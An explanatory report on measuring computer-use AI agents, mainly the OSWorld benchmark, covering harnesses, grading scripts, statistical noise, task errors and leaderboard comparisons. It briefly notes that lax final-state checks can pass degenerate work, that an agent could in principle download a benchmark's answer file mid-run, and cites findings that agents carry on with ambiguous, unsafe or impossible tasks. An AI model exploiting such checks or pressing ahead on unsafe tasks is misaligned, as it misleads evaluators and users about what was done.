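# Measuring how well AI models operate desktops and browsers, and why results differ between products

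## How a model operates a computer and how the result is scored

A *computer-use agent* is a language model joined to software that lets it see a computer's screen and control the computer, usually with a mouse pointer and keyboard. A person types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out in programs that people use, such as browsers, spreadsheets and image editors. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a starting state and a rule for judging the outcome. The headline figure is usually the share of tasks that an agent completed. The model is only one part of what produces this figure, though people tend to quote it as a fact about the model.

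### One task from start to finish

OSWorld, a benchmark of short tasks on a Linux desktop, includes one whose entire instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Epoch AI, a research group, used this task to illustrate a review of the benchmark. Before the agent acts, the benchmark's software starts a *virtual machine* (a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one) and opens a presentation in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint.

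*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes operating a computer as a partially observable Markov decision process. At time t the machine is in a state sₜ, which includes every file, window and setting. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which reveals part of that state, and chooses an action aₜ. The machine moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the loop repeats with a new observation. The process is "partially observable" because the screen may show only six of twenty-four slides, for example, and may not reveal whether the file on disk matches the one in the window.

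Most agents receive a screenshot as their observation. Some also get an *accessibility tree*, a text description of the elements on screen, made for assistive software such as screen readers. The raw tree can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so Xie and colleagues kept only each element's type, name, text, position and size. They also gave the model its three most recent observations and actions, since a model with no record of its last click may repeat it.

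The *action space* is the set of actions the agent may take. In OSWorld it includes everything a mouse and keyboard can do, such as clicking at pixel (300, 540), and the model writes these actions as short lines of Python. There are also three special actions, WAIT, DONE and FAIL. The agent uses FAIL to report that a task is impossible.

A capable agent might duplicate the slides in eight turns. The first screenshot shows the opening slides in a side pane, so the agent clicks a thumbnail there and on the next turn presses End to jump to the last slide. It Shift-clicks the slide above to select both, opens the Slide menu, clicks Duplicate Slide, and presses Ctrl+S. When a dialog box about the file format appears, the agent clicks to keep the current format. It then looks at the new screenshot and answers DONE.

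Several of those turns depend on *grounding*, which means turning an intention such as "press Save" into the right place on the screen. A model can correctly choose Duplicate Slide and still click the line below it. Xie and colleagues listed grounding among the main weaknesses of 2024 models. GPT-4V completed 5.3% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.2% when it also had the accessibility tree, which gives coordinates as text. But adding the tree lowered the score of Gemini's vision model from 5.8% to 3.5%.

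The loop ends when the agent reports that it has finished or given up, or when it reaches its *step budget*, the largest number of turns allowed on one task. Xie and colleagues allowed 15. A later copy of the tasks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, comes with a prompt that tells the agent to try for up to 200 steps. Eight turns fit within either limit, but an agent that selects the wrong slides, notices late and has to undo its work can run out at 15. Some software fits more actions into the budget with *batched tool calls*, in which the model sends several actions in one turn, such as End, Shift-click and the menu, before it looks at the screen again. This saves time, but an unexpected dialog box can intercept half the actions before the model notices. The full record of what the agent saw and did is its *trajectory*.

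The same job takes different steps with another action space. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) adds ready-made tools to the mouse and keyboard, including one that duplicates a slide by number. On a reworded version of the slide task, an agent used one tool to get the slide count and then called the duplicating tool four times. Two of the calls failed because the agent gave a wrong target position. The other two worked, and the agent saved the file and stopped without clicking on the slide pane.

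The reworded instruction specifies that both copies must come after both originals, in the order A, B, A, B. The short instruction also allows A, A, B, B. A person who got the slides in that order would probably just move one of them, but a script that compares files would mark the result as wrong.

Such a script is a *final-state check*, which inspects the machine after the run and determines whether the agent reached the goal. According to OSWorld's documentation, each task file names a checking function, the result to fetch from the machine and the expected result to compare it with. One such function compares two PowerPoint files. Small choices at this stage can also affect the score. In one spreadsheet task on Hugging Face, the software brings the window to the front, waits half a second and presses Ctrl+S before it fetches the file, so an agent that did not save its work can still pass.

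When a task is scored by its final state, a model isn't penalized for reaching that state through unexpected actions, as Epoch AI notes. A script that edits a presentation file directly would therefore score as well as clicking through the application. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model passes those by saying they can't be done.

There are two common ways to average task outcomes into a score. *Binary completion* is the share of tasks finished in full. A *partial score* is the average share of checkpoints passed per task, so it includes credit for unfinished tasks. An agent that passes four of five checkpoints on every task gets a partial score of 80% and a binary completion score of 0%.

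### Model, harness and product

The *harness* is everything around the model: the prompts, tools, memory, control loop and limits. Some authors call it a "scaffold". Every model needs a harness to operate a computer, but how extensive it is and who built it vary from one score to another.

In a *native run*, one model operates the computer through its maker's standard computer-use tool, with no added agent framework. Native runs give the closest measure of the model itself, although the scores also depend on the tool and settings the maker chose.

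An added harness can account for much of a system's score. *OSWorld-Human*, by Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, compares the bare loop of screenshot and click with two more elaborate designs. Agent S2 has separate stages for planning, grounding and reflecting on progress, and GTA-1 includes a judge. The OSWorld scores are 12.2% for GPT-4 with the bare loop, 41.4% for Agent S2 and 48.6% for GTA-1. The extra stages don't explain the whole rise, because the underlying models also changed and the step budget grew to 50 for Agent S2 and 100 for GTA-1. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, therefore labels entries on its *OSWorld* site by type, separating general models and models trained specially for computer use from "agentic frameworks", in which one model commonly plans while another does the grounding.

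A harness may also run a task several times and use a selector to choose which result to submit. This method, called *best-of-N*, can raise a score without changing the model.

Customers buy a model as part of a product, in which the seller also chooses the harness, permissions, spending limits and safety rules. PPT Arena, a leaderboard for edits to slide decks, scores such products. Its runs from November 2026 include Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra and the Antigravity CLI with Gemini 4 Neon. Both the model and the rest of the product differ between these entries, so a gap in their scores cannot be attributed to either one alone.

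Products also differ from benchmark runs by design. The prompt in the Hugging Face copy of OSWorld gives the agent full authority to act and tells it not to ask for confirmation, because nobody will be watching. A company selling an agent that can send mail or spend money has good reason to limit that authority and have the agent ask first. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, adds an ASK action that lets the agent question a simulated user, whereas an agent in OSWorld has to guess when it is unsure.

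### What a score depends on

Seven things can move a score, and a reader who wants to compare two numbers has to check all of them.

- The model, including its exact version and its *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much it thinks before it acts.
- The harness around it.
- The action space. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on the individual components of web pages, every model scored higher with a set of browser tools than when it worked from pixels alone.
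- The budget, in steps, time, money or number of attempts.
- The environment. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, made purely cosmetic changes to the OSWorld desktop. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed three times out of three fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.
- The task version. XLANG Lab repaired many OSWorld tasks in July 2025 and, as XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) records, published the new ones at the same address as the old.
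- The grader.

The wording of the tasks deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because it can change the score. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the checking script would look for, while leaving out details that would make the task trivial. GPT-5's score rose from 57.6% to 68.1% using the same harness, Agent S3. The original score therefore partly measured how well the model guessed what the task's author had in mind.

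### Graders

A final-state check takes few resources to run and applies the same rule to every agent, but it covers only what its author thought to check. Epoch AI found a spreadsheet task in which a user complains that the cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The script tests only whether the zoom level went down, so an agent that zooms out to an unreadable 10% passes.

A human rater would catch that at once, and can also accept a good result that no script anticipated. But human raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Even without time pressure, Epoch AI's own two reviewers could not agree on whether an instruction to "align" a text box on a slide was ambiguous enough to invalidate the task or just loosely worded.

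The remaining option is a *model judge*, a language model that reads a trajectory or a result and decides whether the agent did the task. Benchmarks that use public websites, such as WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, rely on model judges because they need no custom script. Model judges also suit tasks with many acceptable outcomes. For example, PPT Arena uses GPT-6.2 Sol to rate each edited deck from 0 to 5 and takes the median of three ratings. The median limits the effect of a single erratic rating but doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

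One such error is missing changes that never appear on the screen. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used a judge to turn earlier runs into advice for later ones, and the advice made Claude less reliable. They suspect this happened because Claude tends to solve tasks with code, which changed files in ways the judge couldn't see. Their judge gave feedback rather than scores, but a judge that grades from screenshots would face the same difficulty.

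### Environments

Virtual machines make tests repeatable because the benchmark's software can restore a saved snapshot before every task, so each agent starts from the same desktop. They also prevent a disastrous command from harming anything outside the virtual machine. However, these test setups differ somewhat from ordinary work. OSWorld's main set runs on Ubuntu Linux with mostly free software, while most office workers use Windows and Microsoft Office. Epoch AI suspects that this matters little, since there is some evidence that skill on one system carries over to another.

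For web tasks, researchers can host their own copy of a shop, forum or code repository, as the benchmark WebArena does. An agent can then place orders and delete accounts repeatedly, and a reset restores the site each time. A copy leaves out many of the public web's difficulties, such as consent banners, defences against bots and pages that change between visits.

Live websites have all of that, which makes them the most faithful test of a browser agent and the hardest to repeat. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which the agent must find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor for the coming weekend. The scoring script looks for particular elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. The categories overlap here, because the browser runs in a virtual machine but the page comes from the public internet. About a tenth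 of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data in this way. The task files include OSWorld's rating of the risk, from "low" for a local slide deck to "high" for a site that changes often.

### How much of a difference is noise

Suppose that every one of the seven conditions matches and two agents still score a few points apart. Whether the gap means anything depends first on the number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set of tasks of the same kind. The quantity of interest is the agent's success rate on that larger set. For pass/fail scores, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate on the larger set, is

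SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured success rate and n the number of tasks.

If an agent completes 80% of 361 tasks, the size of OSWorld without the eight tasks that need Google Drive, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 361) ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 76% to 84%. For an agent that completes 20.6% of 108 tasks, the standard error is √(0.206 × 0.794 / 108) ≈ 0.039, or about 3.9 points, and the interval runs from roughly 13% to 28%.

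The formula assumes that tasks are drawn at random, but benchmark tasks are not. OSWorld's came from forums, tutorials and its creators' own ideas. The tasks are also not fully independent. Xie and colleagues count 302 starting states for 369 tasks, so some tasks share one. Miller found that allowing for such groups could triple the standard error on a reading test where many questions concern the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. An error of 2.1 points is therefore better treated as a minimum.

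Comparisons between two agents can be more precise than this, because both agents usually face the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every agent, and comparing results task by task removes that shared difficulty from the noise. If agent A passes 304 of the 361 tasks and agent B passes 289, the gap is 4.2 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives the gap a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 2.8 points. The 95% interval then runs from −1.4 to 9.7 points, which includes zero, so the gap could well be luck.

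Now suppose the task-by-task results show that A passed 25 tasks that B failed, B passed 10 that A failed, and both had the same result on the other 326. Only the 35 tasks where the results differ help show which agent is better. The standard error of the paired difference drops to 1.6 points, and the interval runs from 1.0 to 7.3, which excludes zero, so the same two scores that were inconclusive before are now fairly persuasive evidence that A is better.

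Pairing requires results for each task, which a bare leaderboard lacks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld* page provides them for 67 AI systems.

An agent's results on the same task also vary by chance, because models usually choose their words with some randomness, web pages load at different speeds, and one odd click early on can change the rest of the run. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which tasks are in the benchmark and a part that comes from how much the agent's results vary on the same task. The formula above, applied to one run of each task, covers both. Repeating every task K times and averaging the results divides the second part by K and doesn't change the first. In Miller's worked example, where the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, two runs per task cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half,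 and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

An agent's results vary more from run to run on individual tasks than in the overall success rate. *ComponentBench* reran four models on 278 tasks, and no overall success rate moved by more than 1.4 points. But even with browser tools, where these models did best, between 2.5% and 9% of the tasks changed outcome from one run to the next. The overall rates barely moved because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

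The spread is far wider on OSWorld's longer tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 in Agent S3 ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of them and all ten times on about 36%. Picking the best of ten runs could therefore reach at most about 78%, and only with a perfect selector. The 36% figure matters more to someone who wants the same task done every day.

Turning off the randomness in a model's choice of words did not reliably improve results. The average success rate of OpenCUA, a model trained for computer use, rose from 22.6% to 25.9%, while that of a small Qwen model fell from 32.9% to 29.3%. Even with the randomness off, OpenCUA completed only 18.0% of tasks on all three attempts, and Qwen only 16.6%.

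## OSWorld: short tasks on a Linux desktop

The slide-duplicating task is one of 369 that Xie and colleagues released in April 2024. Nine computer science students, all co-authors of the paper, spent about 1,800 hours writing the tasks and the scripts that check them. They adapted 84 of the tasks from older benchmarks. They found few examples online of tasks that involve several programs, so they made up many of those themselves.

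Agents work in real applications on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. These include Chrome, the mail program Thunderbird, the media player VLC, the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, and LibreOffice's programs for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Agents can also use basic tools such as the terminal, a window for typing commands. Of the 369 tasks, 268 involve one program and 101 involve more than one.

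Most of the tasks are short. Abhyankar and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, counted the fewest clicks, keystrokes and text entries that each task requires. The median is six, the number needed to fill the background layer of an open image with green in GIMP. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50. In one of the longest, which needs 104, the agent must mark multiple-choice exam papers and enter the scores in a spreadsheet.

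Setup for the eight Google Drive tasks can fail when the machine's internet address changes. Xie and colleagues therefore accept scores on either all 369 tasks or the other 361, and ask people to say which they used. The choice can change a score by about two points. An agent that scores 86% on the 361 tasks would score 84% on all 369 if it failed the other eight.

The final-state checks use 134 functions, and writing and testing the checks took about two hours per task. One check reads the browser's cookies to test whether the agent deleted Amazon's. A check can award a fraction of a point for partly finished work, so the headline score is not strictly the share of tasks completed.

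The 30 deliberately impossible tasks, 8.1% of the total, come from real users who asked for features that a program had dropped or never had. An agent that answered FAIL to every task would therefore score 8.1%, and in 2024 no model that worked from plain screenshots alone scored that high.

GPT-4 had the best result in the 2024 paper, completing 12.24% of tasks when given the accessibility tree without a screenshot. People completed 72.36%. Their success rate stayed between 70% and 75% for every kind of task, while GPT-4's ranged from 3% on tasks with several programs to 27% on those in VS Code and GIMP.

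### The 2025 repair

Xie and colleagues spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld. XLANG Lab still collected about 300 reports of problems over the next 15 months, many from companies that had run the tasks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. About ten people worked on fixes for two months, and the lab released the corrected version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

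Many of the problems came from websites. The car rental site Budget.com started showing CAPTCHAs (puzzles that screen out bots), and speedtest.net removed an export button one task needed. The team moved some tasks to other sites, set later booking dates, and rewrote some checks to test a page's address instead of its layout.

Other tasks could go wrong before the agent's first turn. One asks the agent to paste a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. The benchmark's software positioned the cursor by pressing the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. If LibreOffice Writer was still loading, the cursor ended up somewhere else. On some cloud machines LibreOffice took a minute to open the first time, so an agent's score could depend on the machine's speed.

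The checking scripts also rejected good work. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, but the instruction didn't specify what to do with the empty line between them, so the team decided to accept both answers. In another case, the authors had marked changing VS Code's background as impossible, and models then found an extension that does it.

XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checks and edited instructions only when it had to, so that scores would stay roughly continuous. Epoch AI says the update changed most of the instructions too. Small clarifications, such as naming a file format, may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, scores from before and after July 2025 come from different tests.

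Epoch AI found that more than 10% of the instructions had changed again since the repair. When someone fixes a task that no agent could pass, later agents score higher without being any better. The name "Verified" never came into wide use, so a score labelled just "OSWorld" could come from any of these versions, and often only the date helps identify which one.

### Epoch AI's audit

Epoch AI's review had two authors. One recorded whether each task could be done by an agent from a terminal alone, whether scripts could replace much of the clicking, and whether the task had serious errors. The other gave a second opinion on a random sample. The published percentages reflect how often the two agreed, so they are best read as careful estimates.

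About 15% of the tasks can be done with only a terminal. Some are meant to be done that way, such as one where the user asks how to force-quit a frozen program from the command line. In others, the agent can choose between the terminal and the graphical interface, such as when it installs a VS Code extension from a file with either one command or a series of clicks.

In about another 30% of tasks, a Python script can do much of the work a person would do with a mouse. One task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. The agent has to look at the screen to see which spreadsheet the user means, but after that a few lines of code are enough.

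An agent can do this without a coding tool by opening a terminal window on the screen and typing commands. Epoch AI observed models downloading Python packages even when their harness had no tool for running code, and shows Claude Sonnet 4 installing two packages to put contact details into a table.

The audit's most awkward finding is that task instructions can be ambiguous. The text-box task that divided the two reviewers asks the agent to align the first text box to the right on slide 3, to the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. "Align" could refer to the text inside the box or to the position of the box on the slide. On two of the slides the box also belongs to a group of boxes, so the "first textbox" might be the top one or the whole group. The intended answer is to align the text in the top box only. An agent that moved the boxes correctly would fail, even though it had shown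 all the computer skill the task requires.

The check for one car rental task is too strict. The user asks to see cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The checking script also requires a time of noon on both days, which is not in the instruction, so an agent that chooses 10 a.m. fails even though it did what the user asked.

The check for the spreadsheet task in which the user asks to zoom out is too lenient. The sheet opens at 260%, so even zooming out to 250% passes, though that would hardly help the user.

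Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, which it considers normal for an AI benchmark. Some tasks have the wrong answer listed as correct. For example, the listed answer for one median price is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't identify. In a third, a user asks what to do about a browser that always opens on the same unwanted website. The natural response is advice, but OSWorld scores the state of the machine.

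Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* after examining 57 runs by three agents that the repaired benchmark had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every recording, and two groups of people rechecked the disagreements and a sample of the rest. In eight runs, the agent had completed the task but the script had rejected its work. Two more runs involved broken tasks, such as a request about the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery.

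That makes ten wrong verdicts out of 57, or 17.5%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 29%. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figure doesn't include undeserved passes like the one in the zoom task. Neither study measured whether strict checks lower scores more than lax checks raise them.

### Interface skill, scripting and guesswork

Epoch AI's percentages allow a rough calculation of how much a score depends on skill with the interface. Suppose an agent passes every task that it can do with a terminal or a script, which is 45% of the total, and half of the rest. Its score is

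0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725

or 72.5%, level with the human figure, though it fails every second task that needs substantial work with the mouse.

By the same calculation, an agent that scores 86% must pass at least about three quarters of the tasks where scripts are of little help. Even if it never fails a scriptable task, it gets only 45 points from those and must get the other 41 from the remaining 55. Scores are therefore weak evidence of interface skill in the middle of the range but fairly good evidence near the top.

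Guesswork is harder to separate out. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity can affect at most 28% of the tasks, since people completed 72%, but the share could be higher because people sometimes guess correctly on ambiguous tasks. Better evidence comes from GPT-5, which scored about ten points higher with clearer instructions written by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the model's failures came from unclear or incomplete instructions. That result is for one model in one harness, and other agents may guess better or worse.

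Scripting and guessing are both part of real computer work, so they are fair ways to complete tasks like OSWorld's. Someone who wants blank cells filled in doesn't care whether the agent clicked or wrote code, and a competent colleague might well write a formula. But success through scripting is a weaker guide to other work, because a script needs a file it can open and permission to run, and a company's booking system may offer neither.

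Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents mostly avoid the interface, use huge amounts of computation to work around clicks, and won't carry their skill over to messier software. The company has a stake in the question. The calculation above counts against the strongest version of the first claim, since an agent that avoided the interface could not score close to 86% on OSWorld. It doesn't show how well the skill transfers to messier software.

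Guessing what a user means is also a skill. Epoch AI calls the ambiguity "highly realistic" in some ways, and one of its authors recalls a manager who gave vague formatting instructions and was upset by the result. The reviewers noticed that people more familiar with the usual standards for slides, images or code were less likely to find a task hopelessly ambiguous. Some of what looks like guesswork is therefore professional knowledge, which an employer would want to measure.

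However, an agent couldn't work out from professional knowledge that it should pick up the car at noon. A good assistant who can't tell what someone wants will ask, but in OSWorld, an agent that guesses will always do at least as well as one that stops to check.

Agents tend to carry on even when a task is ambiguous, unsafe or impossible. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) cites BLIND-ACT, a test of 90 tasks based on OSWorld, in which agents did so in 60 to 90% of such cases. An agent can have this habit and still score well on OSWorld, though this doesn't mean that OSWorld caused it.

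### Above the human figure

Native runs passed the human score in the spring of 2026. The scores below, except the 2024 score, come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies XLANG Lab's official results.

| Date | Model | Step budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (original tasks) | GPT-4 | 15 | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
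| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 73.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 100 | 80.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored less than a point above the human figure, a difference well within the noise. Holo3, which H Company trained specially for computer use, has the same date and was the first model to exceed the human figure by a wide margin. Steel.dev, a site that collects published scores, also lists 86.1% for Qwen3.8 Max in an August entry, rechecked in October. One agent reached 90.2% in July with an added harness that can run code.

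Scores rose partly because the step budget grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. Weaker models gained much less from the extra steps. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, went from 4.4% to 5.0%, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have raised the scores of 2024's models much.

"Above human" is a weaker claim than it sounds, mostly because the humans were new to the software. Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students who had basic computer skills but had never used the programs in the tasks. Their median time was 112 seconds per task, but a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI suspects that they spent much of this time learning unfamiliar software such as GIMP, which an experienced designer or accountant would not have had to do. Similar students got 88% right on 100 web tasks from WebArena, so the 72% human score on OSWorld probably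 has as much to do with its programs and tasks as with the limits of human ability.

The students also worked on the 2024 versions of the tasks, before XLANG Lab fixed 300 problems. Faulty tasks must have caused some of their failures. XLANG Lab kept 72% as its human baseline after the fixes, so the usual comparison is between models on the repaired tasks and people on the original ones.

Claude Fable 5 scored 13.6 points higher than students who were new to the software. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so chance does not explain the gap. The comparison does not show that the model would outdo someone who uses the same software every day.

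OSWorld also has little room left to measure improvement. At 86%, an agent misses about 50 of the 361 tasks, and if Epoch AI's estimate still holds, about 36 tasks have serious errors. The missed and faulty tasks don't match exactly, because lax checks make some faulty tasks easier to pass and XLANG Lab may have fixed others since the audit. But an agent can pass some of the faulty tasks only by repeating a mistake, such as giving 24.93 as the median price. A gain of two or three points at this level may therefore have little to do with skill at using a computer.

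The tasks and their answers have been public since 2024, so a model may have already seen them before it is tested. Epoch AI rates this risk, called contamination, as medium. An agent could in principle also find the answer file online and download it during a run, though Epoch AI knew of no case of this.

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that OSWorld's tasks exercise less than 20% of the features in its core applications, so a model could score nearly perfectly without being tested on most of what that software can do. The researchers built a system that repeatedly rewrites tasks to be harder and broader. Kimi K2.6 fully completed 89% of the starting tasks, 41% after one round of rewriting and 19% after four. Some decline was inevitable because the system looks for tasks that agents find difficult, but a drop of more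 than half in one round suggests that the starting tasks were already close to the limit of what the model could do.

Scores do not always fall so sharply on longer tasks. The tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) have an average of 9.2 subgoals, each of which depends on the one before, and involve an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on them, about eight points below its OSWorld result, though its work was graded by a model instead of a script. The tasks in the official successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), are longer still and take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

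## The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard: one model inside different agent software

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 completed 23.0% of the repaired OSWorld tasks in a native run and 56.0% inside Agent S2.5, a harness from Simular. Both runs had a limit of 100 steps. XLANG Lab's verified leaderboard has several groups of entries like this, with one model in different harnesses. They are the closest thing OSWorld offers to a controlled experiment on agent software.

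A score can be "verified" in two ways. Usually the developers give XLANG Lab their agent's code to run and publish, though the model may stay private. Alternatively, a trusted institution may send the lab its monitoring data and trajectories. Many advertised scores have had neither check. For example, the AGI Company reports 76.26% for its OSAgent, based on 274.52 points on 360 tasks, but neither of the two permitted task sets has 360 tasks.

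The scores below are from Yutori's leaderboard, as of August 2026.

| Model | Harness | Step budget | Code actions | Attempts per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | native run | 100 | no | 1 | 23.0% |
| o3 | Jedi-7B | 100 | no | 1 | 51.0% |
| o3 | GTA1 | 100 | yes | 1 | 53.1% |
| o3 | Agent S2.5 | 100 | no | 1 | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | UiPath Screen Agent | 50 | no | 1 | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | OS-Symphony | 50 | yes | 1 | 65.8% |
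| GPT-5 | Agent S3 | 100 | yes | 1 | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | GTA1 | 100 | yes | 1 | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 | Agent S3 with a judge | 100 | yes | 10 | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent S3 | 100 | yes | 1 | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UiPath Screen Agent | 100 | no | 1 | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | VLAA-GUI | 100 | yes | 1 | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | native run | 100 | no | 1 | 72.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pointer | 100 | yes | 1 | 81.5% |

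*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same o3 scores to two decimal places. The four o3 rows also make the cleanest comparison because they all date from the last four days of July 2025, just after the repair. The two Sonnet 4.6 runs are ten weeks apart, so small changes to the tasks could have affected only one of them.

GPT-5's scores span 16 points, but the lowest and highest entries differ in step budget, code and number of attempts as well as in design. Comparing UiPath's agent with OS-Symphony is fairer because both had 50 steps and one attempt. Their scores still differ by 12 points, which is too much to be due to chance. GPT-5 has no native run on the leaderboard, so it isn't possible to tell from these entries how much either harness added to the model's score.

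### A separate grounding model

The simplest of these harnesses splits the work between two models. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) pairs a general model, called the planner, with a small model named Jedi that does only the grounding. On each turn, the planner uses the current screen and its earlier actions to write the next instruction in words, for example to click the funnel icon beside the search settings. Jedi then finds the icon in the screenshot and returns a click with coordinates. The researchers added no other agent machinery, so that any gain would come from grounding.

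With GPT-4o as the planner, Jedi raised the score on the original tasks from 5.0% to 27.0%, averaged over four runs. With o3, it raised the score on the repaired tasks from 23.0% to 51.0%.

Song and colleagues list results by task type, which support the idea that o3 mainly lacked grounding. In its native run, o3 completed 62.5% of the operating-system tasks, where an agent can often type a command, but only 17.2% of the office tasks, which involve small cells and crowded menus. Jedi raised the office score to 47.9%, but the operating-system score fell to 50.0%, a difference of three tasks out of 24.

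Some of this gain may be specific to the benchmark. Jedi's training data included screenshots that agents had captured while working on OSWorld, so it was trained on the same programs in the same setting. Xie, Deng and colleagues found a similar gain on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of Windows tasks, but their training data included screenshots from that benchmark too.

*GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) adds a choice to every turn. The planner proposes several possible next actions, and a judge, which can be the same model, picks one. If the action is a click, a grounding model finds the coordinates. Keystrokes go straight to the machine. The agent has to choose before acting because it often can't undo an action.

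The grounding model learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for a click anywhere inside the target and 0 for a miss. Earlier models had learned to aim for the exact centre of a button, and their training penalised other clicks that would have worked.

An ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, suggests the judge in GTA1 helps only a little. On the original tasks with 100 steps, o3 scored 43.4% with one proposal per turn and 45.2% with eight. With 50 steps, it scored 41.3% and 43.4%. A difference of about two points is too small to be sure of on a benchmark of this size, though eight proposals scored higher in both tests.

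Swapping the models inside GTA1 made more difference. Using a grounding model with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion added 2.3 points with o3 as the planner and 2.4 with GPT-5. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added about 8 points with either grounding model. The leaderboard's two GTA1 entries use different planners and different grounding models, so the ten-point gap between them is larger than GPT-5's contribution.

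The size of the harness's lead also depends on the baseline. XLANG Lab notes that o3 was not trained specifically for computer use, but OpenAI made a version that was. Savarese and colleagues list that version at 42.9% on the original tasks with up to 200 steps, against 45.2% for GTA1 with ordinary o3 and 100 steps. That is a lead of about two points, compared with 30 points over ordinary o3 on the leaderboard. Training could also have given o3 much of the skill that the harness added.

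UiPath, which sells office automation software, addresses grounding by having the model locate its target twice. The model's first guess landed outside any element on the screen about 11% of the time, so the harness asks for a second guess within the relevant part of the interface. UiPath reports that the second guess always differed from the first, which shows that the model reconsiders, but the second guess could still be wrong.

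### Code as an action

CoAct-1 gives an agent the choice between clicking and writing a program. Song and colleagues divided the work among three models:

- The Orchestrator, which runs on o3, reads the goal and the screen and hands out one subtask at a time. It never touches the computer itself.
- The Programmer, which runs on o4-mini, takes subtasks such as moving files or transforming a spreadsheet. It writes a script, reads the output and corrects the script, for up to 20 rounds.
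- The GUI Operator, which runs on OpenAI's computer-use-preview model, takes subtasks that need the mouse and keyboard. It gets up to 25 actions for each one.

When a worker finishes a subtask, another model summarises what happened, and the Orchestrator receives the summary and a new screenshot. The system clears the worker's memory so that old details don't interfere with its next subtask.

The full system scored 60.8% with a limit of 150 steps. It scored 35.7% with only the Programmer and 50.7% with only the GUI Operator, so the ability to write code added about ten points. Office tasks gained the most, rising from 43.5% to 64.8%. On operating-system tasks, the full system completed one fewer task than it did with only the GUI Operator.

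CoAct-1 doesn't belong with the o3 rows in the table because its score depends on three models. The choice of Orchestrator mattered more than code. The system scored 43.4% with o4-mini instead of o3 in that role, while the click-only version, which used no code, scored 50.7%. That version probably kept the Orchestrator, which would explain why it scored well above the roughly 31% that the GUI Operator's model gets in a native run.

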